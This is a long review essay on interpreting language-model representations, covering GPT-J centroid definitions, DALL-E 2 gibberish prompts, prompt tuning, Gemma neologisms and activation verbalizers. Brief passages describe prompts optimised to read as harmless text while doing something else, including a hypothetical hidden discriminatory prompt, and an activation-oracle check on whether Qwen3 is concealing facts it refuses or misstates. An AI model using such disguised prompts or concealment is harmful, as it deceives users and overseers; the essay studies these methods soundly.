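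A more important objection concerned layer normalisation, the rescaling that GPT-J applies to a vector before each layer reads it:

LN(x) = g · (x − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and g and b are learned adjustments. Without g and b, the result always has the same length, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. So the first layer receives a vector's direction but not its length, and distance from the centroid affects that layer only by changing the direction.

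How much it changes the direction is easy to work out. In 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement is almost always close to perpendicular to the centroid. For a displacement of length d, the cosine of the angle between the new vector and the centroid is then

cos θ = 1.718 / √(1.718² + d²)

Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. By the same reasoning, the cosine between two random points at the same distance is the square of the first figure.

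| Distance from centroid | Cosine with the centroid | Cosine between two random points | Typical definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | Members of groups |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | Mostly groups, some authority and states of being |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.11 | Very varied |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | Very varied |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | Mostly groups again |

Close to the centroid, then, the model receives nearly the same input every time, so it isn't surprising that it gives nearly the same answer. By a distance of 10, the displacement far outweighs the centroid, and the inputs have little in common. This explains the increase in variety without appealing to an ontology.

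An observation that puzzled Watkins supports this explanation. When he sampled points just 0.05 from the origin, their definitions were as varied as those of points about 1.7 from the centroid. If a vector's location determined its meaning, the points near the origin should have had similar definitions, because they are very close together. But they point in every direction, and normalisation stretches them all to the same length, so they end up far apart.

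### Why definitions become vague again

Normalising the first layer's input can't explain why the definitions become vague again at large distances. Two vectors on the same ray from the centroid, at distances 10 and 10,000, have a cosine similarity of 0.99. GPT-J defines them differently even though its first layer receives almost the same input for both.

In his next post, *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins chose ten ordinary words and followed a straight line from the centroid through each word's embedding and beyond, asking GPT-J for a definition at each step. Along the line through "broccoli", GPT-J described a vegetable or plant at distances from about 0.53 to 145. Closer to the centroid, it described a member of the British Royal Family and, closer still, various people in groups. Beyond 145, the definitions were again about groups.

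This is the best evidence in the series that the vector carries information. At a distance of 0.53, random points produce definitions about groups, while a point in the direction of "broccoli" produces a definition of a garden vegetable. So the layers describe what happens in random directions, and distance alone does not determine the definition. A slight tilt towards a real word changes the definition more than a much larger tilt in a direction that training never used for a word.

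Along the line through "Laos", GPT-J's definition changed with distance outwards from a country in Southeast Asia to a member of the Communist Party of Laos, then to a member of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, then to a member of a group with a common interest or activity, and finally to a member of a group with a common characteristic. As the information weakened, the model seems to have used a ready-made phrase about membership and filled in the group with whatever it could still recover from the vector.

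A commenter on that post suggested how a very long vector could lose its information. Each layer reads a normalised copy of a vector but adds its output to the unnormalised original. Suppose an early attention module marks the inserted vector as the word to be defined, and a later one uses that mark to locate the word when the model writes the definition. If the mark has length 1 and the embedding has length 2, the cosine between the mark and their sum is about 0.45. If the embedding has length 1,000, the cosine is about 0.001. Normalisation then leaves almost nothing of the mark, so the later module can't locate the word and the model produces a generic definition.

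The commenter hadn't tested this mechanism and said the details might be wrong. Still, it fits both ends of the range, because a vector close to the centroid also gives the model little to distinguish one word from another. In between, the displacement is large enough to change the direction but not large enough to obscure the mark. That would explain why variety peaked at distances of 5 to 10 rather than at 1, where the real tokens are.

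The borders between definitions were very sharp. The definition changed from a vegetable to a group somewhere between 145.3957 and 145.4402. But Watkins used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If "vegetable" falls from 31% to 29% while "person" stays at 30%, the whole definition changes at once, even though the probabilities have barely changed. Sharp borders in the text are therefore not evidence that the representation changes sharply.

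### Asking for a definition of nothing

Watkins later tried the prompt with no vector, leaving an empty pair of quotation marks. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, published in April 2024, reports the results, along with a repetition of the original experiment on sixteen base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models were three GPT models, seven Pythia models, four OpenLLaMA models, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. For each model, Watkins sampled 50 points at each of a range of distances.

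Most of the models produced the same themes as GPT-J, including holes, small round things and, above all, groups. Eight of the sixteen gave, word for word, the definition of a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. And much of this appeared without any inserted vector:

| Model | Definition of the centroid | Definition of the empty string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-xl | A person outside a particular group or class | A person outside the clergy or a religious order |
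| GPT-J | A member of a group | A member of a group with a common characteristic |
| Pythia 2.8B | "a thing that is not a thing" | A person outside the Latter-day Saints |
| Pythia 12B | A member of a group of people | A person outside the Latter-day Saints |

A colleague with access to the base version of GPT-4 found that it defined the empty string as "A person who is not a member of the clergy". At higher temperatures, its definitions of the empty string included a small round piece of metal, an object with a hole through it, and "a state of being in a state of being". Watkins had expected definitions of emptiness or silence. He said the model behaved like someone guessing the definition of a word they couldn't see or hear.

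That description seems right, and it removes the main reason for reading the themes as a map of embedding space. If a model produces definitions about clergy and holes when no vector is inserted, then getting similar definitions after inserting one is not evidence that the vector represents those themes. The definitions are what the prompt makes likely when the model has no word to define.

One reader's test suggests that training data shapes these guesses. Cosmo-1B, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, completed the empty-string prompt with "the set of all functions from X to Y". A mathematical definition would be odd if the groups and holes reflected something universal about language models, but a single completion is weak evidence.

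Watkins also concluded that the empty-string results ruled out any central role for layer normalisation, since they involve no unusual vectors. This doesn't follow, because the empty string shows what a model writes when it has no information about the word. Normalisation may still explain why some inserted vectors give the model no such information. The control also doesn't explain why the definitions depend on distance from the centroid, since an empty string has no such distance. It also can't explain why "broccoli" persists over such a long stretch of its line.

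The variety of definitions at middle distances may not reflect what the vectors mean. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the vectors must be causing the differences. But a random vector could do this by disturbing the model's calculations enough to tip it from one likely definition to another, much as a higher temperature does. GPT-4's answers to the empty string became similarly varied when the temperature went up. To show that a particular vector means "small round object", one would need to show that it makes that definition more likely than a random disturbance of the same size would.

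### How a common phrase becomes a strange definition

It is still unclear why the Latter-day Saints appeared in the definitions. Watkins speculated that the Church's large genealogy website might have been in the training data, but he recognized that this wouldn't explain why the Church of England appeared far more often than the much larger Roman Catholic Church. He was equally puzzled that the models mentioned communist parties but never Democrats or Republicans.

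A commenter on the post proposed low-temperature sampling as a simpler explanation. Each token only has to be likely given the ones before it. After "a person who is not a member of the", "Church" is a natural choice, and "Church of" has few common continuations. If each of ten words has a probability of 60%, the whole phrase has a probability of only 0.6%, yet greedy decoding prints it every time. The output therefore depends on how often a phrase follows certain words, and the amount of text about a religion or a party may be a poor measure of that.

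Watkins's own data fit this explanation well. When he gave GPT-4's base model the beginning of the definition, up to the word "Church", it continued with the Latter-day Saints in over 30% of cases and with the Church of England in almost all the others. The Latter-day Saints disappeared when he put the empty string in single quotation marks instead of double ones. A deep feature of the model's ontology seems unlikely to depend on the style of quotation marks. The commenter predicted that a temperature of 1 would give a more representative set of definitions, which would be easy to check.

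Another commenter attributed the contradictory definitions, such as "a person who is not a person", to repetition. In this explanation, the model starts with a common pattern, "a [thing] that is not [something]", and then fills the second blank using information from the word it is defining. If there is no such information, it falls back on a simpler tendency to repeat an earlier word. Watkins had wondered whether such definitions meant that the models treated some vectors as a kind of non-entity, but the repetition explanation doesn't require that.

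It also predicts what tests of the model's internals would show. If researchers stopped the model from attending to the first "person", it should complete the definition sensibly, for example with "librarian". If it still wrote "person", the commenter said, that would suggest the definition came from the vector. The logit lens should show the model settling on the repeated word in an early layer, whereas for a real word it should settle on the ending in a later layer. No one in the thread reported running these tests.

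### Subtracting what the prompt already favours

The empty string can serve as a baseline as well as a warning. Instead of asking which definition is most likely with a vector in place, a researcher can ask which one the vector makes more likely than it was before:

score(d) = log P(d | prompt, vector) − log P(d | prompt, empty string)

Here d is a definition, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The following numbers are invented, for a vector a little way from the centroid in the direction of "broccoli":

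| Definition | Probability with the vector | Probability with the empty string | Score (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person who is a member of a group" | 0.020 | 0.025 | −0.2 |
| "a person who is not a member of the clergy" | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| "a garden vegetable" | 0.001 | 0.000002 | +6.2 |

After the subtraction, the vegetable definition scores far higher than the group definition, because the vector made the vegetable definition 500 times more likely and the group definition slightly less likely. A researcher who read only the most likely output would report that the vector means membership of a group.

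The score can be high for definitions that the model would almost never write, with or without the vector. For example, if a vector raises a phrase's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, the score is 4.6. So the researcher should set a minimum probability, preferably before looking at the results, because otherwise she can always find a peculiar definition with a high score.

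The baseline may also be a problem, because inserting any vector changes the prompt, and a very long one may disrupt the model whatever its direction. For many purposes, a better baseline would be the average probability of the same definition across many random vectors at the same distance. A score using this baseline would remove the effects of the distance and the prompt, leaving only what is specific to the direction. Averaged over all the vectors and definitions, this second score is the mutual information between them, the measure from the first section.

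Watkins suggested something similar when discussing later work on sparse autoencoders. He proposed sampling a huge number of points, ranking the most common outputs and filtering them out, so that only the definitions specific to a feature would remain.

### Holes and other striking outputs

Even with a good baseline, a researcher has to decide which outputs deserve attention. In February 2024 Watkins published a "definition tree" for GPT-J's centroid, a branching diagram of likely continuations and their probabilities. Nearly all of them were bland, but one was "a man's penis". *Breaking News* (2024), a post on a personal blog, described this as an encouraging sign that psychoanalytic claims about language might be open to scientific testing.

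A mathematician who commented on the blog said Watkins had cherry-picked the most specific-looking of the tree's many branches, which had a probability of about one in 39,000. The mathematician also doubted that the centroid is a "semantic average". If the vectors for "broccoli" and "sofa" partly cancel when added together, it is unclear what the result should mean. DaemonicSigil had made a related argument under the original post, that the centroid leans towards regions where the language has many words with similar meanings.

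Watkins replied that the empty string and points very far from the centroid gave similar trees without any sexual theme, and that the branch was orders of magnitude more likely than the next definition that wasn't generic. This is a fair response, and in effect it subtracts the prior. It suggests that the centroid vector does make the phrase more likely in that prompt, but it doesn't explain why. The reason could be that many words can follow "a man's", that vague words such as "thing" are used as euphemisms, or just chance. And because Watkins noticed the phrase before comparing it with anything, the comparison doesn't show how surprising it is to find one odd branch somewhere in a large tree. The theme is not among the sixteen that he later reported across models.

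The "holes" raise the same problem. Watkins found a point at a distance of 5 from the centroid. GPT-J defined that point's neighbours either with phrases such as "to make a hole in something" or with descriptions of the sexual degradation of women. He connected the two themes and asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to interpret the material. One reader, a psychoanalyst, found the interpretation poor and thought it reflected how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT more than it reflected GPT-J. Another pointed out that Watkins had a lot of freedom to pick out the most eye-catching patterns, and asked how many unremarkable points he had looked at.

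Watkins answered that he had included the interpretation to have something detached from his own views, and that he wouldn't put much weight on it. That caution was justified, since GPT-4's base model had defined the empty string as "to make a hole in something" when the prompt mentioned a dictionary. An interpreter that learned from similar text is not very detached, and it can fluently explain a theme that appears even when no vector is involved. Neighbouring points also have nearly the same direction, so a cluster of similar definitions around one point is closer to one observation than to dozens.

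### What happened next

Watkins applied the method to sparse autoencoders in October 2024. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes a tool that treats a feature's vector as if it were a word's embedding and builds a definition tree for it. This use is more promising than defining random points because a researcher can check the definition against passages on which the feature is active.

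Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, had used a similar procedure two months earlier. They multiplied a feature's vector by some scale and patched it into a prompt such as "What does X mean?" As with the line through "broccoli", too large a scale produced generic explanations. They hoped to find the best scale automatically by measuring how similar the activation at the end of the prompt was to the original feature. But this similarity kept rising after the explanations had become generic, so a high similarity did not guarantee that the explanation described the feature.

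No one appears to have repeated the GPT-J experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. The evidence for the original pattern comes from small base models from 2023 or earlier and a few prompts to GPT-3 and GPT-4. The small models also differed from one another at large distances, where GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models produced typographical garbage, while GPT-J and the OpenLLaMA models still gave definitions about people who belong to groups.

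## Do nonsense prompts and learned word vectors have hidden meanings?

In 2022, a year before Watkins gave GPT-J vectors that don't correspond to any word, a similar dispute arose about nonsense text in pictures made by OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2. The model could barely spell, so most of the writing in its pictures was gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that some of this gibberish had a stable meaning. For example, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" seemed to mean birds.

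### Words found in pictures

Daras and Dimakis could only send prompts to DALL-E 2 and look at the results. They asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the nonsense words in it as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. When they repeated the experiment, they got "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest. A picture of two whales talking about food contained a string that produced seafood.

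They openly acknowledged that some strings produced random images and that finding a reliable one took a lot of experimentation. It was also easy for a string to count as a success, since rain or tractors would have suited the picture of farmers as well as vegetables did. Daras and Dimakis even accepted birds, because farmers might discuss birds that interfere with their vegetables.

A clear set of pictures doesn't show that a string has a meaning, either. In AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves*, Janelle Shane tried "wltlttf", a paint colour name from an early neural network, and DALL-E 2 returned crisp, identifiable images for that too. According to an analysis in The Conversation, DALL-E 2 always draws something because it can't reply that it doesn't understand a prompt. GPT-J had to define the empty string for much the same reason.

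The research analyst Benjamin Hilton found that the supposed meanings changed with the rest of the prompt. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, the string said to mean bugs produced sea-related things when he added "3D render" and grandmothers when he added "cartoons". Daras replied that the strings worked in easy prompts but not in hard ones, where a small change could shift the output randomly. Hilton conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds every time. His best guess was that this happened by chance, but Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* reported that he also said the string might look like the Latin name of a species.

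The Latin explanation has the best evidence. CLIP, the model that turns DALL-E 2's prompts into vectors, cuts unfamiliar words into shorter tokens. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, pointed out that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares tokens with the beginnings of *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names for the swift and weaver families. He also invented "Flyosus wingensis", which produced flying insects, and "watosus swimensis", which produced aquatic animals. A Latin-looking ending therefore seems to have been enough for DALL-E 2 to draw an organism, while the English fragment influenced which one. Another of his strings, "Uccoisegeljaros", assembled from the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced birds.

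Millière said only that tokens might partly or wholly explain the bird string. The Conversation doubted that they were the full explanation, because removing single letters from the gibberish changed the images in very specific ways. But removing a letter can change how the software splits a string into tokens, so this observation is compatible with the token explanation.

### A word or a trigger

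A string could reliably produce pictures of birds without being a word for "bird", just as a fire alarm reliably makes people leave a building without being a word for "leave". To count as a word, the string should make a similar contribution to many different prompts, including ones that its discoverers never tried.

"Apoploe vesrreaitais" partly meets this standard. It worked in prompts for a cartoon and in several other styles, but some of those pictures showed flying insects, so its contribution may be closer to "something that flies" than to "bird". When Daras and Dimakis combined it with the bug string in a prompt of the form "X eating Y", only some of the images showed birds eating bugs. The bug string does worse. It is unreliable even alone, and it lost its supposed meaning when Hilton added one ordinary word.

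Real words are a useful comparison because DALL-E 2 didn't always handle them properly. When Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, gave it prompts such as "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", the images often showed both the animal and a wooden bat. Across 17 prompts with ambiguous words, 80.3% of the images showed two senses of the word. Properties also leaked from one object to another. For example, "a fish and a gold ingot" produced golden fish. Across six prompts of this kind, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of the images, compared with 15.2% for control prompts that left out the word it came from.

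A string that sometimes fails to produce its usual image when combined with other words may still be a word for DALL-E 2. A fairer test would put "bird", "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and a few dozen random strings into the same hundred prompts and count the images with birds. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds nearly as often as "bird", it would be reasonable to call it a synonym in that model, though it might not be one in other models. Millière's "farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a smaller system with different training data and a different way of splitting up text.

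Even a perfect result would not reveal a hidden concept. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to the one for "bird". If they are right, the string is an odd spelling of a concept that already has a name.

### Prompts that work but read as something else

Researchers found the DALL-E 2 strings by chance. A researcher can also choose a behaviour first and use optimisation to find vectors that cause it. She then knows what the vectors do, so she can check whether a description of them is right.

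Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, ran such a check on the practice of reading a vector by its nearest token. They began with prompt tuning, in which training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only a short list of vectors that accompany the input. With suitable vectors, GPT-2 will label movie reviews as positive or negative. Khashabi and colleagues asked whether they could find vectors that did this while their nearest tokens spelled out any text they liked. They minimised

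ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p; D) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

where p is the list of L learned vectors, ℓ is the error on the labelled examples D, t is the chosen text and E(t) is the list of its token embeddings. The second term keeps the vectors close to the chosen text, and γ sets how much closeness matters. With γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning. Most of their experiments used 0.01 and started the search at the embeddings of the chosen text.

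They used 62 texts, including 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection. To read the result, they replaced each learned vector with the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it. The last column below gives the word overlap between this reading and the chosen text, where 100% is a complete match.

| Task for GPT-2 Large | Accuracy without a chosen text | Accuracy with an irrelevant text | Word overlap (F1) |
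|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average. One prompt, used to sort news stories by topic, reached 89.2% accuracy even though its nearest tokens read as an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. Another was used to grade movie reviews, and its nearest tokens read as a line of computer code. The hypothesis also covers contradictory text, such as an instruction to flip the sentiment of a review, but the main experiments used unrelated text.

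Khashabi and colleagues found that correct descriptions of the task were no easier to match than irrelevant texts. The average relative loss of accuracy was 1.6% for correct descriptions and 1.4% for irrelevant texts. In the movie-review task with two grades, the loss shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were harder to match to a chosen text, and with only four tokens the overlap fell below 60%.

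The geometry makes this less mysterious. A vector p reads as token i whenever

p · e_i > p · e_j for every other token j

where e_i and e_j are token embeddings. Infinitely many vectors satisfy these conditions for the same i. A prompt of fourteen tokens has fourteen vectors that can all move within such regions, and the network's many layers can turn small movements into large differences in output.

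GPT-J's definitions of "broccoli" stayed the same along a long stretch of a line, which only appears to conflict with this result. Watkins moved in a direction he had fixed in advance, whereas Khashabi and colleagues searched for movements that would change the behaviour but keep the reading. They showed that misleading vectors exist near almost any text, but not how common such vectors are when nobody has optimised them to mislead. They do say that ordinary tuned prompts also tend to read as irrelevant words.

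The nearest words are sometimes useful. In some of the looser matches, "terrible" replaced a word in a prompt for grading movie reviews, and "Category" appeared in one for sorting news, both of which fit the real task. But "Messi" and "GoPro" appeared in the same way, and a reader who didn't know the task couldn't tell which words were relevant. Nearest words can therefore suggest what a learned vector does, but the researcher has to check the suggestion against the vector's behaviour. Khashabi and colleagues argue that this check also matters in practice, because a company could rank job applicants with a learned prompt that discriminates against a minority and show its customers the harmless text nearest to that prompt.

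### Is human vocabulary too small?

Nearest-word readings might also fail because no existing word fits the vector. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines sort the world into different concepts, so familiar labels will often be misleading. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that surprised experts, and the general idea behind it still has no name. Researchers later extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, which suggests that people can learn some machine concepts once someone isolates them.

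They propose inventing words, or neologisms, for such concepts. If part of a network tracks something like sentiment, they would call it "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from what people mean by the word. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into a label. In the bark example, a researcher who had named her vector "dog-M" might have looked more closely at the silent greyhounds.

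One objection to coining new words is that people can describe a new concept with a longer combination of old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, much as English would be harder to use without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim in their paper's title, because it doesn't show that any machine concept is impossible to describe in existing words.

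Their first experiments added one new token to Gemma, an open language model from Google, and trained only that token's embedding. One such token made Gemma's answers more varied. Without it, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7 when guessing a number between 1 and 9, so a hundred guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, while ten uniformly random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new token in the prompt, Gemma needed far fewer guesses.

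Another new word was meant to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. Hewitt and colleagues then trained the word on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When prompts put "extremely" before the new word, Gemma's answers scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. With "extremely not", they scored 3.2 and included some refusals, which Gemma tended to rate poorly. Training had never included "not", so the new word passed a small version of the combination test that the DALL-E 2 strings had mostly failed.

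### Teaching a model a word and asking for its definition

A larger study followed. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT. To teach it a word for single-sentence answers, they took 700 questions and added "Give me a ~ answer" to each, with the new token in place of the mark. A strong language model supplied three single-sentence answers per question, and Gemma's usual long answers served as the contrast. Gradient descent then changed the new embedding and nothing else. In its standard form, the loss is

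loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β r(y⁺))

r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

Here x is the question with the new word, y⁺ is a single-sentence answer and y⁻ is a usual one. p and p₀ are the model's probabilities during and before training, β is a fixed scale, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term trains the model to make y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, and the second trains it to make y⁺ more likely than it was before training.

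Gemma could partly describe the new word even though the training data never did. Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms, or for a description of "~ responses", and supplied the opening words of the reply so that Gemma would comply. For the word for incorrect answers, Gemma's output included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Nothing in the prompt suggested this, so some of the information must have come from the learned vector.

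For longer definitions, they put twelve questions to Gemma and had a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. Then they ran what they call plug-in evaluation. They removed the new word from the prompt, put the definition in its place and measured how far Gemma's answers moved from their usual character towards that of the training data:

share of gap closed = (score with definition − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

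The table gives this share for the new word, the long definition and the best single-word synonym Gemma offered. A figure above 100% means the answers went further than the training data.

| What the new word should produce | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
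| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Hewitt and colleagues call some of the synonyms machine-only, meaning that people see no connection between the words but they have a similar effect on models. In an earlier, informal trial with a new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma's output falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among its synonyms. Yet when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

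The label "machine-only" depends on the researchers' own judgment of what looks unrelated. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing and write less. Ordinary words in the same slot also had very different effects. With "record", answers still averaged 42.8 sentences, so the form of the request alone doesn't shorten them, but "text" reduced the average to 17.7, almost as low as "lack" did. It is hard to say how remarkable "lack" is without comparing it to randomly chosen words.

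Other synonyms probably reflect the word that training started from more than the concept being trained. Hewitt and colleagues started each new embedding from a neutral existing word, either "accurate" or "single". The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma produced "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", none of which had much effect. Repeating the training from several unrelated words would show which parts of a definition don't depend on the starting word.

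### What the plug-in test measures

The plug-in test is better than judging whether a definition sounds plausible, because it can reject a fluent but useless description, as it did with "solitary". When a definition passes, the researcher knows that it has about the same effect as the new word on one measured property of the answers, in one kind of prompt.

That is much less than having the same meaning. The wrong-answer row shows this best. The model that supplied the training data had instructions to give factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers. The long definition was instead an instruction to produce random words, strings of characters, misspellings and refusals. It scored 127%, higher than the new word itself, because gibberish is also incorrect. Someone following one instruction would behave very differently from someone following the other, but the score measured only how wrong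 the answers were.

A good definition can also fail the test. "Detailed" is a reasonable synonym for a word that produces long answers, but it scored −6%, perhaps because Gemma's usual answers were already detailed. A small model may also be unable to follow a correct description. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of each of five concepts in the prompt, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on average, while the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%.

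The questions used to collect the long definitions also trigger the behaviour, because each ended with "Give me a ~ answer". If the word for wrong answers works, Gemma's account of that word may therefore be wrong. Gemini, which wrote the final definition, also saw the style of Gemma's replies as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed Gemma's repeated use of "like" and put that in the definition. Such a definition summarises Gemma's outputs, so its success in the plug-in test is weak evidence that Gemma can report what the vector does.

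A stricter test would use more contexts and compare whole answers. For each prompt x, a researcher could compute

D(x) = Σ_y p(y | x, new word) · log [p(y | x, new word) / p(y | x, definition)]

which is zero only if the two versions make every possible answer y equally likely. In practice she would estimate it from sampled answers. The contexts should include negations and combinations, since a new word may behave differently there. Words that Hewitt and colleagues trained with a single sentence pattern closed 101% of the gap in that pattern, but 75% across a wider set of patterns and 52% when a prompt contained two new words. Training with many patterns raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. The researcher should also try each definition on the other concepts. The definition of the wrong-answer word mentions refusals, so it might do nearly as well as a definition of the refusal word.

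None of this tests whether human vocabulary is too small, because all seven concepts already had plain English names. A better test would use a word they trained in another experiment, for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. English has no everyday word for such answers. Gemma produced them 66.7% of the time with the new word, compared with 28.1% when given five examples instead. The answers were often short, but the model had learned more than brevity, since only 3.9% were short when the prompt also called for numbers. If Gemma could write a definition that worked in place of the word, that would be evidence that ordinary language can describe at least one concept people had no name for.

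## Does a description come from the model studied or from the model describing it?

Gemma defined words that researchers had taught it. More often, one model (the verbalizer) describes an activation taken from another, and its description may be correct without using any information from the activation. If the description came from the verbalizer, the question or the researcher instead, treating it as evidence about the representation is circular.

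### Answers that don't need the vector

A verbalizer may answer from facts it learned in training rather than from the activations it is given. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, has learned about the persecution of Falun Gong and the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, but it tends to refuse questions about them or to answer falsely. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers gave the model's activations to an activation oracle and asked it whether the model was hiding anything. The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from harmless ones every time. But it was a further-trained copy of Qwen3 and had learned the same facts. On these two topics, it sometimes revealed more when the researchers inserted no activations.

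A verbalizer's answer can also come from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues took activations from a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin and asked a verbalizer for the official currency. It answered that the currency was "indeed the Shekel" when the question said it must be the shekel. But when the question offered the forint only as a guess, the verbalizer answered that it was not the forint but the New Zealand dollar.

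Circularity can enter at the grading stage too. If similar language models write a description and grade it, the grader may approve it because of an association that both models learned in training. A grader that sees the original text can also fill in whatever the description left out. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, guard against this by showing a separate judge model only the description and a question. They then give the judge a description of a very similar text with a different answer, and compute

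score = log [p(y | right description) / p(y | description of the similar text)]

where p(y) is the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer y. Suppose the texts are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores zero, however sensible it sounds.

Finally, the researcher may have chosen the list of possible answers in advance. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, and only about 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. On a multiple-choice version with four options, the oracle scored 66%. A language model that saw only a word or two of the text, such as "Wait", scored 47%, a difference of about three questions on the 15-question test.

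### What the input text gives away

Li and colleagues tested whether the answers could come from the input text by using a baseline that receives only text. The questions came from six sets of factual questions used in earlier work on verbalizers. In the usual procedure, the target model processes a phrase about, say, a country, and the verbalizer receives the resulting activations and a question about the country's currency. In the baseline, an ordinary copy of the model receives the phrase and the question as plain text. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both target and verbalizer.

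| What the question asks for | LIT (trained verbalizer) | Patchscopes (untrained) | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
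| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With another model, Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61 for LIT, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for text only. The Patchscopes figures are rough, because its average on Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation one job at a time instead of in parallel.

These questions can't distinguish a verbalizer that faithfully reports what the target worked out from one that recovers the country's name and looks up the currency in its own memory. Either would also score about 0.64, because the verbalizer and the target are both copies of Llama and know the same currencies. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence of privileged information.

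For the second explanation to work, the activations must preserve enough of the text. Li and colleagues checked this by inversion, training a model to write out the text that produced a set of activations. They trained it on passages from a collection of 8.8 million, using activations from layer 15. Given the activations for every token, it recovered unfamiliar text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. The output kept the sentence's structure but lost its details. For example, a team's move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became a move to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

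They then gave an ordinary Llama the rebuilt text and the question, without any activations. It averaged 0.64 over the six sets, compared with 0.61 for LIT using the same layer. The average was 0.31 when the text was rebuilt from a single activation. Patchscopes scored 0.10 with one activation inserted at one layer, although it does better under its usual, more lenient scoring.

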